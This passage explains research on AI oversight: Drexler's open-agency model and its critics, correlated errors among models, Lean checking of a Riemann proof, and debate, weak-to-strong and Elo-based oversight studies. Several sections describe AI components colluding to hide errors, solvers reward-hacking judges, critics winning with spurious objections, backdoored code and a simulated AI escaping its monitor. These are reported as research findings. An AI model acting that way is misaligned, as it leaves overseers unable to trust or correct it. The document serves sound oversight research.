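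A whole system can also behave in ways that none of its parts would. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* gives the example of harmful corporations made up of good people, and notes that an organisation's goals can be very hard to change. Drexler partly anticipates this in his 2019 report. He says a system of services may drift towards acquiring resources even if nothing in it wants them, much as a plant grows towards light, and he calls for more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

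### Whether a single agent would do better

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his critique, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. He also noted that networks trained on a whole task were already beating systems whose parts people had designed, and that a single system would be more efficient if most tasks draw on the same abilities.

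Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* partly answers this by dividing roles but not competence. He accepts single agents for fast, narrow tasks such as driving. But building a factory or developing a drug takes many skills over a long time, and he thinks that merging the planning, work and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and simplify nothing. Events have partly supported both Drexler and Ngo. Developers built very general models, as Ngo's point about shared abilities would suggest, and then wrote software that calls them for separate steps.

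The drawback of Drexler's answer is that if one model fills every role, the planner, the critics and the monitors all have the same weaknesses. The commenter who gave the example of corporations noted that people could give a single agent a deadline and a budget too, so the main safety advantage of using several components must come from their ability to check one another.

Something also has to coordinate the components. Ngo worries that a service able to combine the others for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and long-term plans, so it would resemble the agent Drexler wants to avoid. He expects Drexler to reply that bounded services could also do the coordinating, in which case the two disagree about whether a coordinator made of bounded services could compete.

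Competition could also push people out of decision-making. Ngo argues that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice. The company might then let AI make its decisions, with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. But in his report, Drexler argues that competition gives companies little incentive to hand over strategic decisions.

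That is plausible as long as the work takes much longer than the decisions. But Gwern's arithmetic about human checks implies that the incentive to remove people grows as AI does the rest of the work faster.

Keeping the final choice may give people little control. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* calculates that picking one plan out of four billion conveys only 32 bits of information about what people want, as much as four typed characters, while a detailed plan contains thousands. The hospital's committee conveyed less than two bits by choosing from three plans. Drexler's design also lets people state goals and ask for revisions, which is probably how they influence the outcome most.

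Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, recommends Drexler's work but notes that Drexler says little about when people would want agents anyway, or how a world of powerful services might go badly wrong. Cotton-Barratt reads Drexler as describing what people could build, not predicting what they will. On this reading, competitive pressure makes people less likely to use the design where it matters most, but doesn't refute it.

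### Collusion between components

The hospital's monitors would be useless if they helped the chart reader hide its errors. Drexler argues that designers can make such collusion very difficult. Collusion is easiest when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely and interact repeatedly, and when it can succeed without all of them cooperating. Designers can instead use many different systems with conflicting tasks, restrict their communication, give them no memory between cases and let any one critic expose a problem.

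Suppose ten critics each have a 20% chance of reporting a flaw that the planner tries to hide. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If the critics are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is still 20%.

Restricting communication may not be enough to stop very capable systems from colluding, because each might predict what the others would do and act on that prediction. This should be easiest for copies of the same model, so diversity among the systems is probably the most important of Drexler's conditions. It is also the hardest to arrange when only a few companies build the leading models.

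Components can also fail together without colluding. Two models trained on similar text may both misread the same abbreviation, even if they never communicate.

### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose a project has $n$ steps, each step goes wrong with probability $e$, and a checker catches a share $c$ of the errors, which someone then corrects. The chance that the whole project succeeds is

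$$\left(1 - e(1-c)\right)^n$$

If a project has 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and no checker, its chance of success is 0.99^20, or 82%. A checker that catches 90% of errors reduces the failure rate per step from 1% to 0.1% and raises the chance of success to 98%.

Now suppose half of the errors come from blind spots that the checker shares. It catches none of those and 90% of the rest, so it catches 45% overall:

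| Checking | Errors caught | All 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 81.8% |
| One checker | 90% | 98.0% |
| Two checkers that miss errors independently | 99% | 99.8% |
| One checker with shared blind spots | 45% | 89.6% |
| Any number of checkers with the same blind spots | at most 50% | at most 90.5% |

A second independent checker removes nine tenths of the remaining errors. But if the checkers all miss the same errors, a hundred of them would barely improve on one.

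The formula assumes that one uncorrected error ruins the project, that corrections always work, and that the checker's false alarms never lead to new errors. It also assumes that errors at different steps are independent, though dependence between steps is less dangerous than dependence between the worker and the checker. Without a checker, the chance of success lies between 80%, if no two errors ever fall in the same project, and 99%, if they always occur together. Errors that cluster in a few difficult projects would therefore make the average project more likely to succeed.

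### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that they make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that allows for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

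Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models' answers match, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would match if their errors were unrelated. For questions with $k$ options it is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. A $\kappa_p$ of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and 1 means that they always give the same answer.

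Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always fully confident. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 65% of questions (0.64 + 0.04/3). Suppose instead that both are right on 70% and give the same wrong answer on another 10%, so they agree on 80%. Their $\kappa_p$ is then (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether 39 models' written answers to difficult questions were correct, without showing them the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This partly reflected real accuracy, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and only 67%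 of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

They also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in three collections of 20 to 349 models. In the collection of 71, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random.

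Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option may be especially tempting, or the official answer may be wrong, in which case good models will be marked wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for tempting options by measuring how strongly each one attracted other models. Pairs drawn from 38 newer models still shared more wrong answers than chance predicted. The excess was about half as large among pairs whose writing had the least structure in common. The study measured shared structure by how much space a file compressor saved when it compressed two texts together. Differences in meaning between the texts didn't predict fewer shared errors, so two models that give different opinions may still be poor checks on each other.

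### How many independent votes a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven model families. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the panel is worth

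$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion, that a larger panel can't add independent evidence without limit while its errors remain correlated.

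The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar tests the best judge beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the answers counted as errors are reasonable readings. But by the same measure, human annotators provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation.

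*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates what correlation does to a majority vote on yes-or-no questions. As the number of models grows, the error rate approaches

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $a$ is each model's accuracy, $\rho$ measures how strongly their errors go together, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With 90% accuracy, an unlimited number of models would still be wrong 2.1% of the time if $\rho$ is 0.4, and 6.3% if it is 0.7. With independent errors, the rate would fall to zero.

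Planning depends on forecasts, and different models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. The comparison probably overstates the models' shared faults, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the people answered different questions.

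Models still differ in useful ways. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) calculate that always picking the right model from a set of 21 would cut errors by 54% compared with the best single model. But this requires already knowing which answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of multiple-choice questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The best model scored 90.5%, and a majority vote only 84.3%. A project can therefore benefit from several models when it can test their answers, as with code or proofs, but otherwise it may do better to use the best one.

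### Whether any component is critical

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* claims that people can use powerful systems without trusting each one, because the structure is robust and "no component is critical". In one sense, no judge on Kohli's panel is critical, since by the same formula removing one would only reduce the panel from 2.18 independent votes to 2.14. But the judges are dispensable because they largely repeat one another, and the panel was still wrong on 28% of questions.

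The claim holds when components fail independently. When they don't, whatever they share becomes critical, even if it has no role of its own in the design, such as a model that fills several roles or training data that several companies used. The evidence that more accurate models make more similar mistakes is a particular problem for Drexler, who expects the design to work at superintelligent levels. But that evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice tests, and it doesn't show how often a model assigned to find faults would miss another model's errors in a long project.

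Checks of a different kind are less likely to have the same blind spots. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) argues that the reliability of AI agents depends mainly on how engineers put the parts together. He recommends giving each part only the permissions it needs, checking the format of every request, setting budgets and stopping conditions, and simulating actions before taking them. For example, ordinary code can enforce a $200 spending limit regardless of what a language model outputs. This supports Drexler's view that structure can control components nobody fully trusts, at least for spending and access.

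Code can't tell whether a handwritten dose is 1 mg or 7 mg, though, so the hospital would still depend on a second reader for that. The hospital should choose the second reader that catches the most of the first reader's errors, even if another is more accurate overall. A second reader that reads 99% of charts correctly will catch none of those errors if both readers misread the same 1% in the same way.

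## Judging work that the overseer could not do

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of computer code, more than anyone can read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he presented the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Even so, other experts certified within a day that the proof was correct.

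### How computers checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge's code is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does. The kernel can do this without any insight into prime numbers, and the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. Scientist AI's designers hope their estimator can similarly judge ideas from a generator that nobody has to trust.

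*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four things they confirmed. Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

1. Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent programs compared them.
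4. The logic is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Computers did most of this work. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it relied on no extra assumptions. One independent checker took 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had found the proof. Anyone could run the same checkers again, so this connection gave less reason for suspicion than it would in most fields.

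Checkers can have bugs too, and Lean has had one that affected its soundness, its guarantee never to accept a false proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using several kernels helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

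That left people with the first item on the list. In ordinary notation, the statement is that for every complex number $s$,

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0 \text{ and } s \notin \{1, -2, -4, -6, \dots\}, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function and $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is the real part of $s$. An expert can read this line and the definitions behind it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement in Mathlib well over a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

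A formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis can be wrong and still pass every other check. Suppose it covered only zeros whose real part is greater than 1. The zeta function has no such zeros, so the theorem would be true and easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof, but the result would have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis.

Such mismatches do occur. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that readers must run some tests before they rely on AI-generated code. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open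 since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is the subject of a similar dispute. According to the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the company presented its result as part of a famous prize problem, although the problem's official description excludes this weak form of existence proof. Lean can confirm every line of the code without settling the dispute, because the complaint is about which theorem OpenAI proved.

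### Why most work has no such check

Lean can settle a question only if someone can write down exactly what they want and the answer follows from that by logic. Neither condition holds for the hypothetical hospital's summary of a drug trial. To formalise "a good summary", staff would have to define everything a doctor might need to know from the paper. A reading of a scanned chart is right if it matches what happened to a patient, and no proof can establish that.

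Software falls in between, because people have to choose the tests. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI models argued about answers to a set of programming tasks, and the arguments exposed cases where the official tests didn't match the task description.

Scalable oversight is for the remaining work, where a person or a weaker AI system has to judge something they couldn't have produced. The methods below are meant to make judging the work easier than doing it, but none gives the certainty of a Lean proof.

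### Testing an oversight method with experts

If nobody can judge a piece of work, it is hard to find out whether an oversight method judged it correctly. Bowman and colleagues addressed this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), using an approach called sandwiching:

1. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts.
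2. Non-experts do the task with the model's help, using the oversight method under test. They get no help from experts.
3. Experts grade the results.

If the non-experts perform nearly as well as experts, the method has let them use knowledge they couldn't check directly. Researchers hope it will also work on tasks where no human expert is good enough.

A model with uneven abilities may perform better than non-experts but worse than experts in one field, and better than both in another, so researchers have to find a suitable task for each model. This gets harder as models overtake the experts. Many newer experiments therefore use mathematics or programming problems with an answer key, which takes the place of the experts and which researchers hide from the overseer.

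The people who judge the AI's answers in such an experiment can be a weak point. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually right. It identifies people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe as an obstacle, and concludes that giving such judges useful help is difficult.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

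In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues asked what a strong model learns from a supervisor that makes mistakes. A small model played the part of the human supervisor:

1. The researchers train the small model on correct answers to a task.
2. The small model labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
3. A large model trains on those labels.
4. A second copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

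The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small model scores 70%, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model scores 84% after training on the weak labels, PGR is 14/20, or 70%. A PGR of 0% means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the large model's score.

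The large student model can outdo its teacher here because it learned a great deal in pre-training, and the labels mainly have to show it which of its abilities to use. Suppose a clerk at the hospital labels 10,000 charts and gets a fifth of them wrong at random. The errors have no pattern, so the simplest rule that fits the labels is still the correct reading. If the clerk instead misreads one abbreviation every time, the student can learn that pattern too, and a better student may copy it more exactly.

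### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). In outline:

1. Two copies of a model take opposite sides of a question.
2. They argue in turns, and each can point out flaws in the other's case.
3. A less capable judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. If the debate is part of training, the winner gets a reward at the loser's expense.

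The proposal rests on the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. At the hospital, one copy might argue that a trial shows a drug works. The other might reply that the effect disappears once the patients who dropped out are counted, and cite a table that the judge can check even if they couldn't have analysed the trial themselves.

In experiments before 2025, debate tended to help the judge when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and helped less, or not at all, when the judge could see everything. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the debaters passing information to the judge, and that part isn't evidence that a judge can follow a difficult argument.

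Several newer experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both on disputed factual claims. Debate raised judges' accuracy by 6.9% overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5%.

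*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each question, judges chose between a true statement and a false one, and about half of the judges began with a wrong belief about the subject. They answered, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

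With debate, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The debate result is encouraging, but less so than it looks, because that group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so judges who guessed again would also have improved. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, and at that size 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Combining people's answers gives stronger support. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

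Reading the debates had mixed effects on AI judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. The accuracy of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is worse than guessing. Most of the larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little and could easily make them less accurate.

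Panels of AI judges didn't solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss a debate until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The judge in the minority usually switched to the majority's answer, and in panels of copies it did so more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models, as one would expect if copies of a model share its errors.

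### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Neither debater has to defend an answer it considers wrong, and the judge sees the whole problem. They tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

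They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column shows how many points debate added compared with consultancy:

| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
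| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

The two small gains in programming could be chance, and the large gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. This is the more useful correction in training, since rewarding a model for wrong answers teaches it to produce more of them.

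In the first two rows, the debaters are ahead of their judges at solving problems by almost the same margin, but only one judge benefited. The successful pairings were the three in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge.

The judge also has to examine the criticism. When gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it had done so in only 16% to 31%, because it tended to report the disagreement rather than check the claims itself. The judges in the successful pairings continued to do their own checking when they had a critic.

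With five pairings, this is only a plausible hypothesis, but it suggests a simple test. Before relying on a critic, the hospital could give both the critic and the judge a few hundred summaries that specialists have already graded. If the critic is no better than the judge at spotting the bad ones, or if the judge stops checking the summaries itself, debate is unlikely to help. The hospital could also skip the rebuttals, since they added nothing measurable and the critic's first statement produced nearly all of the gain.

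### Debate as a training method

Judging is harder during training because of reward hacking, since the model tends to find whatever weakness its judge has.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They had the correct answers but used them only for measurement. One network, with different prompts, played both the solver and a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

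Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy, after an early peak, went down. It was learning to persuade the judge. In a field without an answer key, the developers would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at recognising wrong answers, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important in practice than the higher peak, which was modest:

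| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Using the unrounded figures, the performance gap recovered is

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = 0.45$$

The "weak" score in this calculation is that of the same model trained without a critic, whereas Burns and colleagues would have used the supervisor's own score. The supervisor here is the judge, which solved 66.7% of the problems on its own. With that as the weak score, debate recovers 76% of the gap, but training without a critic already recovers 56%. A PGR figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which score was counted as weak.

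Debate did not work without adjustments. In early trials, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance, but it also prevents critics from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and methods, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

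Another of their trials shows how much depends on the judge. A critic learned to classify solutions correctly when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Letting the solver answer the critic then restored accuracy almost to the level of the ordinary judge with one critique. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but the two results don't conflict, because Elasky and colleagues tested fixed models with judges that could reason for themselves.

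All of these results come from mathematics, where every problem has one right answer. Debate is meant for subjective questions, where Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

### How far behind an overseer can be

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest and borrow the Elo rating from chess. The overseer has a rating $E_G$ and the system it oversees has a rating $E_H$. The overseer's chance of winning is

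$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer with an equal rating wins 50% of contests. One 200 points behind wins 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 24%, and one 400 points behind wins 1 / (1 + 10), or 9%.

These ratings apply to one domain, such as finding faults in code. Engels and colleagues relate them to a general rating $g$, for which they use Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. They assume a curve with three parts:

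$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

When a player's general ability is below $g_1$, the player is too weak for a little more of it to help, as with toddlers at chess. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill in the domain. Above $g_2$, more general ability adds no skill, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. When models wrote programs for a simple counting game, the programs' results followed this pattern.

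The curve explains why a single overseer can be adequate in one domain and useless in another. Suppose a system is 400 general points ahead of its overseer, and both follow the same curve:

| Domain | Gap in domain rating | Overseer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both have reached the maximum skill | 0 | 50% |
| Each general point adds half a point of skill | 200 | 24% |
| Each general point adds one point of skill | 400 | 9% |

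In practice, overseeing and being overseen are different tasks with different curves, which Engels and colleagues estimated in four games. In Mafia, a group has to identify the hidden opponent among them. In Debate, a judge has to pick the correct side. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a hidden fault in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated story.

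In Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat, presumably because equal gains in ability for both debaters cancel each other out. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the model that planted the fault more than it helped the reviewer, mainly because stronger models more often produced a program that worked. The faults they planted in working programs were no harder to detect.

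An overseer far less capable than the system it must oversee may do better to proceed in stages. It first oversees a slightly stronger model, which, if that succeeds, oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game against a system of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for either side. Against a system 400 general points ahead, the overseer has an even chance of winning. With one model in between, the overseer at each of the two stages has a 200-point advantage and a 76% chance of winning, which makes the overall chance 58%. With three models in between, the overall chance falls back to 52%. Without the initial 400-point advantage, putting one model in between lowers the chance from 9% to 6%.

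With the best number of stages, the estimated success rates against a system 400 general points ahead were:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Debate looks much safer than the other games, but in those games a player who acts at random almost never wins.

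These figures are not reliable forecasts for real systems. The models are old, they were prompted to play the opponent, and a monitor in a story has little in common with a company's security staff. The estimates for staged oversight also assume that the curves stay linear and that the stages are independent, though a mistake at one stage could well carry over to the next. The calculation does show that the success of oversight depends as much on the two slopes and the starting advantage as on a lead in general ability. Designers can influence the slopes and the advantage through the task they give the overseer and the information they let it see.

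The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the reasoning that models write out before answering reveals less than it used to. An overseer that relies on reading this reasoning may become less effective even if the gap in general ability between it and the model stays the same.

Oversight also has to succeed more than once. If each new generation of models brought a 10% risk of permanent failure, the chance of avoiding such a failure would fall below one half after seven generations, according to the formula from Engels and colleagues.

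## Deciding which outputs people should check

If the hypothetical hospital's specialists checked everything its assistant produces, the assistant would save them little work. They have to choose which outputs to check, and to choose well they need a way to predict which ones are wrong.

### Signs that an answer may be wrong

The easiest way to decide which outputs people should check is to use test results by domain. The hospital already knows that the assistant misreads 40% of charts and gets 3% of programs wrong. Morris and colleagues suggest that jaggedness profiles could help users set their expectations in the same way. But a domain score gives a neatly typed chart and an illegible one the same 40% chance of error.

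The model's stated confidence might help identify the outputs that need checking, if it tracks how often the model is right. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* describes a 2015 experiment in which an image classifier trained only on meaningful pictures labelled random static as a robin with more than 99.5% certainty.

Staff can test the assistant's calibration by grouping its past answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. If it was right on 70% of the charts for which it stated 95%, they can read "95%" as 70% from then on. This corrects the calibration but not the discrimination, so if the assistant states 95% for every chart, staff still can't use its confidence to decide which charts to check.

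Disagreement between a model's repeated readings of the same chart can also help flag errors, but only random ones. A second model may catch systematic errors, provided it doesn't make the same ones.

A trained error predictor can also learn about systematic failures. This is a separate model, trained on past jobs that reviewers have marked right or wrong, that estimates the chance of error on a new one. It can use the age of the chart, the quality of the scan, the assistant's confidence or, if the hospital has access to them, the assistant's activations. It might learn that the assistant often makes errors on charts from before 1995, even when it is confident and consistent. However, people have to mark the training examples, and mark new ones whenever the assistant or the charts change.

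### The trade-off between answers and errors

Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to someone else, when an error is likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant's confidence in its chart readings is perfectly calibrated. Out of 100 charts, it is 90% confident about 40, 60% confident about 30 and 20% confident about the last 30. It would then read 36 + 18 + 6 = 60 charts correctly, as before. The hospital can choose how confident the assistant must be before it answers:

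| Confidence required | Charts answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Right minus wrong | Right minus five times wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 40% | 20 | −140 |
| 60% | 70 | 16 | 23% | 38 | −26 |
| 90% | 40 | 4 | 10% | 32 | 16 |

*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) defines two measures of how well a system chooses which cases to hand over to people. Precision is the share of abstentions in which the answer would have been wrong, and recall is the share of all would-be errors that the system avoided by abstaining. With the 60% requirement, the assistant hands 30 charts to staff and would have misread 24 of them, so precision is 80%. It would have misread 40 charts in total, so recall is 60%. Raising the requirement to 90% increases recall to 90% but lowers precision to 60%, because staff receive many charts that the assistant would have read correctly.

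The best requirement depends on what an error costs. If a right answer is worth 1, abstaining 0, and a wrong answer costs $k$, then answering with a probability $p$ of being right pays on average when $p - k(1-p) > 0$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

When a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. When a wrong answer does five times as much harm, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 83% sure. This is why different rows are best in the last two columns of the table.

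### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models are prompted to answer only if they are confident, and they can't use search or other tools. One question asks for the energy content of a type of coke to one decimal place. "24.8" counts as correct, "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

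The company then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate, which is really a rate of wrong guessing:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This formula excludes correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Of the questions Astra failed to get right, it answered 59% incorrectly, and on the rest it gave a partial answer or admitted that it didn't know. The 59% is not the share of all Astra's answers that are wrong.

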